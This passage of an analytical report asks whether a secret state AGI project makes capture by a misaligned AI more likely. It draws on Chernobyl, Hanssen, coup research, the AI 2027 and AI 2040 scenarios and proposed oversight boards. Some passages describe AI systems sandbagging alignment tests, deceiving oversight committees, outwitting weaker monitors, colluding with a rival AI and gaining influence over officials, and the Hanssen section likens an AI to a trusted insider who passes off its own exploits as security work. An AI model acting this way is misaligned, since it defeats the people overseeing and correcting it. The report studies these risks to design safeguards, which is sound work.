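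Engineers found this out in 1983 while starting up an RBMK in Lithuania. The design institute wrote to the other plants and said that restrictions would be necessary. But according to INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the IAEA's safety advisers, people widely assumed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise, and the operators' instructions gave no clear warning. On April 26, 1986, the operators at Chernobyl had raised almost all the rods during a test. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

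Soviet officials mostly blamed the operators when they explained the accident abroad that summer, and the IAEA's advisers largely accepted this until they learned more about the design. The Soviet Union had more than a dozen RBMKs, and all had the same flaw, which left them open to a common-cause failure.

Foreigners still found out about the accident within two days, because radiation set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant, and the Soviet government announced it that evening. If a ministry were captured, neighbouring countries would have no such physical signal to detect.

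Private companies conceal faults too. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had concealed crucial information from its regulator, its customers and pilots. But regulators around the world had grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, and by early 2020 the committee had obtained and published embarrassing messages between Boeing employees. Private ownership did not prevent the concealment, but outsiders could expose it and ground the aircraft, and airlines could buy from Airbus.

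Establishing what had happened in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, took much longer. A military laboratory there accidentally released anthrax spores in April 1979, killing at least 66 people. The laboratory was part of a biological weapons program banned by a treaty the Soviet Union had joined. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took away hospital records. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who investigated the outbreak from abroad, found the meat story plausible for years.

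President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. By then Meselson and his colleagues could visit the city, and they asked victims' families where each person had been in the days before falling ill. Their 1994 article in *Science* showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Two local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores.

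Sverdlovsk is a discouraging case for anyone hoping to reverse a capture. A capable outside expert examined the evidence he could get and reached the wrong conclusion, and the people who could correct him had to wait until the government fell.

American officials also kept a medical scandal quiet for decades, which suggests that such secrecy is possible outside a dictatorship like the Soviet Union. From 1945 to 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how much of it the body retains. With perhaps one exception, the patients did not know what the doctors were giving them. In 1947, a commission official wrote that the agency should not release documents about human experiments if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

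A 1986 congressional subcommittee report on these and other experiments got little attention. Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the Albuquerque Tribune, identified several of the patients and told their stories in 1993. President Clinton then appointed an advisory committee, which found that the government had sponsored about 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most were probably harmless. But the committee concluded that officials had kept information secret partly to avoid embarrassment and legal liability, which would not be a lawful reason to classify it today.

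Congress had the main facts seven years before the government responded, and it took named victims, a persistent reporter and a sympathetic energy secretary to get that response. A report that an AI system had slanted a thousand budget decisions would have no named victims, so it might be even easier to ignore.

### Why the Navy's secret reactors have been safe

The US Navy has run reactors on submarines and ships since the 1950s. Their designs are secret, one office controls them, and the program says it has never had a reactor accident. It has had small leaks, and two nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, though investigators did not find that a reactor failure caused either loss. This is an excellent record for a centralized, secret state program, and it counts against any simple claim that such programs hide their faults until they cause a disaster.

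Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the program for more than 30 years, made one office responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so nobody could blame a fault on another department. He personally interviewed officers before accepting them. Crews learned how a reactor works and practised on real ones on land, so they were much less likely than the operators at Chernobyl to be ignorant of how their reactor would behave. Rickover also placed his own representatives at the laboratories and shipyards, and they reported problems directly to him.

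A separate examining board tests the crew that runs each ship's reactor. Civilian nuclear safety experts, first at the Atomic Energy Commission and later at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, have reviewed new designs. Two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, have developed reactors for the program. The program's director now serves for eight years, longer than one presidential term, and answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy.

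The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 compared NASA with the naval program and found that the Navy's engineers were much better at raising bad news. The Navy program's managers were expected to look for objections themselves if nobody disagreed with a technical decision. The shuttle was a public, civilian program with constant press coverage, but that openness had not been enough to make NASA listen to its engineers.

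The Soviet navy also built reactors in secret. In 1961 its submarine K-19 lost cooling to one of its reactors at sea. The submarine had no backup cooling system, so crewmen went into the reactor compartment to improvise one, and eight of them died of radiation within weeks. The two programs were equally secret and used similar technology but had very different records, which suggests that management and independent inspection can matter more than secrecy.

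A state AGI project could copy many of these arrangements, but it would have trouble recreating the conditions that made them work. Rickover's engineers chose water-cooled reactors early, after problems with a design that used liquid sodium, and then improved them gradually. They could measure temperature and pressure, and a reactor does not behave differently under inspection. The Navy also had a strong reason to be careful, because an accident in a harbour could have closed ports to its ships. AGI developers would be building something new every few months, and officials who feared China might not wait for a prototype to run for a year.

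### The spy who worked for the spy-catchers

Robert Hanssen is probably the closest human parallel to a misaligned system in a trusted position. He worked in Soviet counterintelligence at the FBI, which is responsible for catching foreign spies in the United States, and spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He betrayed dozens of sources, at least three of whom were executed, and handed over American plans for nuclear war.

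*A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, found that Hanssen was not a master spy. He put Soviet money in a savings account under his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. His colleagues saw him as a devout Catholic with six children and strong anti-Communist views. The FBI's security program relied on trust. In 25 years, it never gave him a lie-detector test or asked for a statement of his finances, and it reinvestigated his background only once.

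His colleagues and superiors had several chances to become suspicious:

| When | What happened | What the FBI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | Hanssen gave sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was questioning | Colleagues informally tried to limit his access, but nobody put the breach on file |
| 1990 | His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash | A supervisor dismissed the report |
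| 1992–94 | Hanssen broke into colleagues' computers, then reported this as a discovery about poor security | Nobody questioned what he had done |
| 1995–2001 | He tried to install password-breaking software | A security manager accepted that he wanted to connect a colour printer |
| 1995–2001 | He searched FBI files for his own name and address | Nobody checked the search records, because no one had accused him |

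Hanssen got away with the break-in by presenting it as helpful security work, and an AI system could do the same by reporting a weakness it had already used. A year before the inspector general's report, a commission under William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA, concluded that poorly protected case files let Hanssen gather secrets undetected, according to Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002).

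In 1985 and 1986, the FBI and CIA lost nearly all their important Soviet sources. A six-person FBI task force investigated, but the files were so disordered that it could not establish which employees had known about two of the lost sources. The task force reported in 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

A second spy, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, was responsible for some of the losses. He and Hanssen had betrayed some of the same people within months of each other. When the two agencies finally investigated together, their 1993 report listed 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations but had no similar list for the FBI. After Ames's arrest, the FBI kept looking for another spy, again in the CIA. Its investigators settled on an innocent CIA officer and sent the Justice Department a 70-page report on him. Several senior FBI managers doubted that he was the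 right man, but the report left out their doubts.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General blamed the FBI's reluctance to suspect its own staff. It also found that the CIA's investigators could not act as a counterweight because the FBI did not treat them as equal partners. Having two agencies was not enough, because they also needed access to each other's files and the standing to challenge each other's conclusions. The same would apply to two AI developers, since one could easily spend years arguing that a fault was in the other's system.

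Hanssen followed the hunt on the FBI's own computers. In 1999 he found the investigation meant to catch him, learned the CIA officer's name within a day, and decided to warn the Russians. The FBI could not identify Hanssen until late the next year, after it bought material from Russian intelligence files.

The inspector general made 21 recommendations, including a permanent unit to look for spies inside the FBI and a senior post there for officials from the CIA and other agencies. By 2007, six years after Robert Hanssen's arrest, the FBI had created the unit but had still not fully adopted measures to track suspicious behaviour by its own employees, according to Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest*.

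An AI system would be easier to investigate in some ways. Engineers could record everything it did and test a copy in a thousand staged situations to check whether it behaved consistently. Closer monitoring might have deterred Hanssen, who told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. But his spying also left evidence with other people. His wife found money, and a foreign service had a file on him. An AI system whose aim arose by accident would leave no such evidence, and it might be running in every office that could investigate it.

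### Coups and the case for more than one supplier

Rulers who fear their own armies often create other armed forces to balance them, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. These forces might include a presidential guard or a militarized police force that reports to the interior minister or the president, outside the military's chain of command. Erica De Bruin explains in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that the aim is to have troops who could stop a coup near the palace and other likely targets.

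In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) used data on security forces in 110 countries over 50 years and found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with separate security forces. She considered two possible reasons. Separate forces might make it harder for plotters to coordinate, or they might give some soldiers a reason to fight back, since a new regime could disband a guard that had served the old one. She compared 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and found much more evidence for the second reason.

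Matthews studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters were more likely to succeed if they captured the leader, and much less likely to capture a leader who had an independent presidential guard. Gutmann praises De Bruin's data but says his own research left him unimpressed with how well counterbalancing, such as keeping an independent guard, prevents coups. He also wonders how her results on coup success would change if success were measured differently.

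Counterbalancing doesn't reduce the number of coup attempts. A ruler who creates a new force is more likely to face an attempt in the following year, perhaps because the army resents the new force. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that De Bruin could not rule out that rulers instead create new forces when they already expect a coup. The increase appears after rulers create militias or intelligence services, but not after they create presidential guards or militarized police.

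A failed coup can also escalate into civil war. De Bruin (2016) points out in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* that about a quarter of civil wars begin with a split in the security forces after a failed coup, and that armed counterweights make this escalation more likely. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but another in 1965 led to civil war.

If counterbalancing works by giving some people a reason to resist, a government gains little from separate forces that all depend on the same AI. Suppose the army, the police and the presidential guard each have their own commander, but one state project supplies the systems that plan their operations and fly their drones. The guard's officers would still have reason to resist a coup, but their equipment might not work for them, and copies of the same system would have no reason to defend the guard against the army. If that system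 were misaligned, the three forces would be no better a check on it than a single force.

Buying from a second supplier might restore some of the balance. The supplier's staff would want to protect their own position, much as a presidential guard does, though their AI system might share the first one's fault or cooperate with it. De Bruin's results also suggest that a second system strong enough to resist the first could turn a quick seizure of power into a long fight between automated armies, a risk that the probability models leave out. Some people might still prefer such a fight to permanent capture.

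In *Seizing Power*, Singh argues that soldiers join the side they think will win a coup, whatever they think of its cause. He based this theory on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He counts a coup as successful if it removes the government for at least a week. During the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had far more military power than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's supporters persuaded people that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters began to doubt that their own troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament.

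People plotting a coup must each guess what the others will do, and they can't safely ask. Copies of one AI system might hardly face this problem. If each could predict that the others would reason as it did, they could act together without sending messages that could be intercepted. A government that puts one supplier's AI throughout its forces might therefore remove the uncertainty that has caused many coups to fail.

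Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects that seven of the eight detailed cases behind Singh's theory come from Ghana, and that beliefs sometimes matter as much as expectations. In Tokyo in 1936, more than a thousand soldiers seized part of the city, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a major television station and announced that they had won, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

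The Turkish case is fairly encouraging. The plotters controlled one channel, and the president needed only one other to show that they were lying. Similarly, a government that relied heavily on one AI system would be safer if its officers could still reach one another through a channel the system did not run.

These statistics describe sudden, open seizures of power, mostly in countries where coups are common. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin says her book concerns countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. The statistics are even less informative about gradual capture, in which no troops move and no officer has to choose a side.

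### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Politicians and AI researchers often compare AI with nuclear weapons, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons thinks analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: who is in command, what safety means, and the Manhattan Project itself.

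Gibbons accepts that the analogy is useful as a warning against giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which does its damage directly, a released model is available for the public to use and improve, and much of its damage comes later, when other people misuse it. A state project therefore has one advantage, because it could keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but very few people would still decide how to use the model.

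In *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), the historian Adam Tooze argues more broadly that people facing an uncertain future tend to pick historical comparisons with a comforting end. The nuclear arms race is a popular comparison partly because governments managed it. The naval reactors deserve the same suspicion, because their success is what makes them an attractive model for AGI.

*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), by two specialists in nuclear policy, argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Whether a state project would have independent inspectors is a domestic question, and a government could settle it without waiting for China.

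The most serious weakness of the nuclear cases as evidence about capture is that the dangerous technology had no aims of its own. The bomb could not deceive Groves as Fuchs could. A badly designed reactor will fail in the same way whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so an engineer who finds the flaw can usually fix it. Hanssen did adapt to the people looking for him, which makes his case more relevant than any of the nuclear ones. But he was a single employee with a mediocre record, and the FBI never considered giving him control of the whole bureau.

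## Scenarios and expert ratings

The atomic bomb had no aims of its own, so studying a secret project whose product does have aims requires a hypothetical scenario. The best known is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. They tell the story month by month, drawing on feedback from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies.

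AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. Its authors wrote the "race" ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then added a "slowdown" ending, their best guess at how people could stay in control from the same starting point. They recommend neither. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though most of them expected it somewhat later.

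### How the company and the government draw together

In the story, the government becomes more involved with OpenBrain without anyone deciding to nationalize it. In late 2026 the Defense Department starts buying more of the company's services. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, a model that hacks almost as well as the best human hackers. Someone suggests nationalization, but the president's advisers persuade him not to do it, and he only adds security requirements to the company's contract. China then steals the model, and military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team.

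By the summer, everyone who works on the models needs a security clearance. OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathize with AI safety, because it fears they might become whistleblowers. British government testers have an agreement to see models before deployment, but they learn nothing, because OpenBrain counts only release outside the company as deployment.

In September a new model, Agent-4, does most of the company's research and runs its cybersecurity, but it is misaligned. Its predecessor finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if they had been holding back. Tools that read the model's internal activity also detect warning signs. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and China's leading lab, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

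A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times in October. The White House responds by expanding OpenBrain's contract to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees, who manage the project together. This is soft nationalization, since the government helps run a company it doesn't own. The committee votes 6–4 on whether to keep using Agent-4. The ending depends on which side wins, so two members switching sides would change it.

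### The race ending

In the AI Futures Project's race ending, six committee members vote to carry on. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear without fixing the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. The older models that monitor Agent-5 are far too weak to catch it, except for Agent-4, which is on its side. Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees reassuring evidence and nothing alarming, and in November the committee gives it more autonomy.

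By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress are consulting Agent-5 directly, and most people with access talk to it for hours every day. Agent-5 might be able to stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it gains influence through good advice and small political favours. The scenario describes December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. By mid-2028, officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. The AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario describes the US government as "sufficiently captured by the AI" that it is very unlikely to shut the system down. In 2030, a successor system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

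This ending involves no state project. The White House has a plan to use the Defense Production Act to transfer the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors to OpenBrain, but it never carries the plan out. The competitors survive but do nothing to prevent the capture. In July their models are only approaching what OpenBrain had in January, and by September OpenBrain's AI is making a year's worth of progress every week. This resembles Cotra's worry that a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in ability.

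DeepCent's model does recognize what Agent-5 is doing in early 2028, but it is misaligned too, and the two systems agree to support each other against the humans. Having a second developer with AI good enough to see the fault did not make that developer's country safer.

### The slowdown ending

If six members vote to slow down, OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which increases its expertise about fivefold. They ask isolated copies of Agent-4 the same questions and get contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see what it is planning. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

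The president pools the country's computing power only after this, in November, because OpenBrain has lost its lead as a result of the delay. He uses the Defense Production Act to close five competitors' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent. The competitors' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, which avoids the legal trouble that an open seizure would cause. The scenario describes this as a form of soft nationalization, but it leaves the country with one government-directed AGI project, which counts as a state project in the sense used here.

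Pooling therefore gives the people correcting the AI more time, but it doesn't help them find the fault. A leak, a divided committee and a group of outsiders had already revealed it while the competitors were still in business.

The new committee has five to ten technology executives, some of them from the merged companies, and five to ten government officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the written rules that the AI follows. Every member can read the others' conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot in secret. These 10 to 20 people now control the most powerful AI in the world. The scenario leaves open whether they eventually hand control to Congress and the public or keep it. If they used the AI to end democracy, that would be an AI-enabled coup, not capture by a misaligned system.

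Avoiding capture also takes some luck. By April 2028 Safer-4 is much more capable than the best people in every field, and AI systems have written most of the evidence that it is safe. The researchers know that if it is misaligned, they will find out too late. It turns out to be aligned, though the authors admit that this ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions. If Safer-4 had been misaligned, the merger would have given it half of the world's AI computing power.

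Something similar happens in China, where the government starts merging its AI research into a collective led by DeepCent in mid-2026 and gathers most of the country's computing power at one site. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent is afraid of falling behind and settles on an alignment method that seems as if it will work. Its next model gives officials plenty of evidence that they can trust it, and they deploy it in the army and the government.

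Safer-4 suspects that the Chinese model is only pretending to be aligned, and American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts so. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse to hand over the weights, but they agree to run tests that Safer-4 has designed, and the model passes. The Americans ask whether it could have tampered with the tests, since it has been running security at the data centres, but the discussion makes no progress. The next month the model secretly offers to betray China, and in 2030 it helps bring down the Chinese government.

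In the story, a pooled project in America helps people stay in control, and a pooled project in China ends in betrayal by its own AI. This can't show that pooling caused either result, because China also has less computing power and fewer alignment experts. We can learn more from the failed warning. The Americans had a second system of similar ability, and it was right about the fault, but the Chinese had good reason to ignore a warning from their enemies. American companies that accused each other's models would have a milder version of the same problem.

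Events in 2026 also differed from *AI 2027*, in which a single leading company grows steadily closer to the government. The Pentagon had several good suppliers and spent much of the year trying to drop one of them, Anthropic.

### A plan with public research and many developers

In July 2026 the same organization, the AI Futures Project, published a recommendation called *AI 2040*. Its preferred policy, Plan A, would delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that he wanted the final stretch of AI development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

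In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause the training of new models. When training resumes in 2030, almost all AI research is public, though people's use of AI stays private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains that rival labs and outside auditors could then see how each leading model was trained and raise the alarm, and that it would be very hard to build a hidden loyalty into one.

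Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, describes the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek would still train the models, but in data centres that both countries monitor and under a capability limit that the two countries raise together. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything each model did and report anything suspicious to people. Governments would control the pace of development much more tightly than they do now, without reducing the number of developers.

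This is nearly the opposite of a secret state project. It would restore most of the outside scrutiny that classification removes, so many more people could look for a common-cause failure. But public research would also make such a failure more likely. If dozens of companies read the same research and adopt the same best method, a flaw in that method could affect every model at once.

Plan A also ends with people deliberately giving up some control. In Alexander's account, once researchers are very certain that AI systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments give the systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that nobody can use the weapons in a coup. People would still make policy, but a fault that had survived ten years of checks would by then be very hard to correct.

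Some readers thought public research was a mistake. One argued in an online discussion with the AI Futures Project that somebody would probably publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. They wanted to limit advanced AI research to people with security clearances, with American and Chinese officials constantly present in each other's labs. One of the scenario's authors replied that such limits would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the dangerous method, and each could run it in secret. Secrecy would keep criminals from getting the method, but the two governments are also the organizations best able to hide a large project.

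### The other plans, and where a state project appears

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimates and the range of odds that five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

| Plan | What the United States does | Who builds the leading AI | Years from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Odds that it happens |
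|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees on a verified slowdown with China | Dozens of companies | About 6 | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's program and spends the extra time on safety | One project under the president | About 2 to 3 | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | Private companies | About 1.5 | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | Private companies | About 1.1 | 40% | 10–20% |
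| D | Races at nearly full speed | Private companies | About 1 | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Halts progress for at least a few years | Nobody during the halt | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

The state project is Plan B. The president merges the staff, computing power and algorithms of the major American labs into one project that he ultimately controls. Other countries can't check what it is doing, because the United States won't admit foreign inspectors. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president is under pressure either to hand control to the AI systems or to escalate towards war.

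Lifland gives Plan B a 50 percent chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, twice Plan D's. Supporters of a state project could fairly cite that comparison, since the authors consider Plan D the most likely future, but Plan B also allows two or three times as long for safety work. In Plan C+, where regulation gives private companies some of that time, the figure is 45 percent. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his exact numbers, so the five-point gap between Plans B and C+ means very little. His estimates rise with the time each plan allows, and they don't show whether merging the labs would help if the schedule stayed the same.

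Hamamoto also reports that the authors have "complicated feelings" about Plan B. They think a good version might slow development for longer than Plan C would. But a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown, which would add more concentrated power and an earlier risk of war to the dangers of a race. A defender of Plan A adds in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* that government surveillance would be a worse danger under Plans B, C and D, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would see less of how it was trained. That argument is mainly about abuse by people.

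A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that it left out a scenario in which the US government takes over the AI companies. The reader argued that voters dislike the companies, so a candidate who promised a takeover could gain an advantage over the other candidates. The reader also doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, or that it could make a deal with China if it did.

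The objection is mostly wrong about the text. Plan B puts the labs into a single project under the president, and Plan C refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which also has a merger. But the reader is right about the motive. Both mergers happen because of competition with China, not because voters demanded public ownership in an election. *AI 2040* also has no plan in which the government takes over the labs and then slows AI development under an agreement with China. That combination is the best case for nationalization, and Lifland's estimates don't cover it.

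### Ratings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rated the risks of four possible futures. Barnett and Scher were on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about misaligned AI for many years. Aaron Scher doubts that aligned systems could defend the world against every lethal new technology. Their ratings are the closest thing to a direct comparison of a state project with private development.

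| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ability to halt AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation of private companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

A state project rates better than private companies on misuse because it would keep powerful models away from terrorists. It rates worse on war because rivals would see it as part of an arms race, and worse on lock-in because it would concentrate power. Lock-in means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

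Barnett and Scher rate loss of control "High" for both because they consider it the default result of building superintelligence soon, whoever builds it. In their view, nobody knows how to give such a system the right aims or even inspect the aims it has, and the necessary research could take decades. A government that took over the labs would face the same unsolved problem. They count its ability to apply safeguards centrally as an advantage, but they also define the US National Project as a race to build superintelligence and establish control over AI worldwide. So they compared a hurried state project with hurried companies. They rate loss of control below "High" only in futures that slow AI down, much as Lifland's estimates improve when there is more time.

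The scale has only three levels, so two futures with quite different risks could both be rated "High". Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would have no reason to accept either rating, and might find that the number of developers matters a good deal. Barnett and Scher's agreement with Lifland is also weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be, because Larsen, the lead author of *AI 2040*, used to do research at Barnett and Scher's institute, and both groups start from the belief that superintelligence is near and very dangerous.

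Barnett and Scher make one point that favours a state project, which is that a pause gets harder to coordinate as more organizations become able to do advanced AI research. A merged project could stop on one order, and another country would have fewer sites to inspect. It's unclear whether anyone would give that order, and one of Barnett and Scher's open questions is how a national project could recognize that its own strategy had become too dangerous. They also don't think light-touch regulation can last, because they expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes important to their armies and economies.

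### Tabletop exercises and surveys

A tabletop exercise could test the question more directly than a story, because the players can do things the organizers didn't expect. The exercises behind *AI 2027* helped make its account of what each side might do more concrete. But *AI 2027* doesn't report how often the AI won, or whether it won more often against one project than against several.

At a forecasting workshop, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts what part the US government would play in developing an AI that could do ten years of AI research in one year. The economist Sebastien Laye described the results in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). The participants saw advantages in government leadership, especially for security and coordination, but doubted that officials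 could manage the work directly, because private companies employ most of the leading researchers. Laye concluded that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible and argued for a public-private partnership instead.

The workshop covered what the government could and probably would do, and Laye reports no rating of how likely an AI system would be to take control under either arrangement. No exercise or survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have addressed that question separately.

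Similar groups of players could face the same crisis, with the same hidden fault in the leading model, the same lead over China and equally good inspectors. Some groups would have one state project and others three companies. The organizers would record whether the players noticed the fault, how long they took to act, and whether they had anything to replace the model with. Even then, a person would have to play the AI. *AI 2027* compares guessing the strategy of such a system to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Adding more players to the exercise would not make the guess easier.

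## Proposed safeguards for a state project

In the scenarios, a single committee is usually responsible for controlling a government-backed AGI project, but researchers have proposed much stronger safeguards. Nobody has tried these on an AGI project, although parts of them come from nuclear regulation, car factories and satellite communications. Most aim to restrain careless managers or ambitious leaders. A misaligned system would be harder to restrain because, unlike a person, it could have copies working in every office responsible for checking it.

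### A board with the power to refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed design. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven safety features for an American project. She asks how to make such a project less dangerous if the government creates one, and takes no view on whether it should.

Her main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give it the legal power to approve or forbid training a much larger model, or using a finished model for particular kinds of research. Its appointment rules would follow those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five experts to that board, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to one party. Unlike the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only make recommendations, the new board could give orders. It would judge only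 whether a step was technically safe, and others would decide questions such as how to negotiate with China.

Finding suitable members could be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research.

The board might review a model before its main training, after it, before staff start using the model, and whenever the project wants to give it access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is below a set limit. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. In *AI 2027*, six votes out of ten are enough to keep using Agent-4, so a two-thirds rule would have blocked that decision.

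The burden of proof matters even more than the voting rule. If the evidence is ambiguous, the project has to wait. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a system much more capable than those of 2025. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time, and she thinks it should accept this.

The project would also need to be able to stop quickly in an emergency. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run by contacting one designated person, who would carry out the request at once. The longer the halt lasted, the more senior the people who would have to approve it. The employee might have to justify it to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and to the board a few hours later. Toyota's factories similarly let any worker on the production line stop the line by pulling a cord.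 A saboteur could abuse the rule, but a false alarm would delay the project by only about an hour.

The designated person would not talk to the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. This is one of the few proposals clearly designed for a hostile system. It would work well against a model that did something alarming, but nobody would have a reason to call if a misaligned model behaved normally.

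For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, would have to decide on each objection, whereas many government agencies record objections and then do little about them. The employee could appeal the decision, and someone else could present her case so that her managers never learned her name. The channel would make up for some of the weaknesses in whistleblower law. But if the project's own AI read staff messages, it might still identify her.

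The project would also have an internal audit team to check that staff followed the rules and to look for ways the safety methods could fail. This team might have its own inspector general, like the one who oversaw the reconstruction of Afghanistan. There would also be a risk-monitoring team whose only job would be to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people who wanted to proceed would not also be estimating the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody has a well-established method for making such estimates.

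The board would also approve limits on automated research, including how much authority AI systems doing research could have and how much they could speed up the work. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might have to do at least 30 times as much reviewing to keep up, so a project with 50 reviewers would need at least 1,500. A speed limit may be the design's best protection against a misaligned system because it works even if nobody suspects a problem. But a government in a race would want to relax this rule more than any other.

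The remaining features would make it easier for the government to slow down. One team would develop ways to verify that other countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. Another would track China's progress and plan for crises. It would be separate from the developers, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.

### Safeguards designed against coups

In Forethought's report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks. If a government goes ahead anyway, they say it should "coup-proof" the project. They would prefer a public-private partnership to nationalization, and would let several organizations sell access to the project's systems. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the project, and no official could make too many decisions alone.

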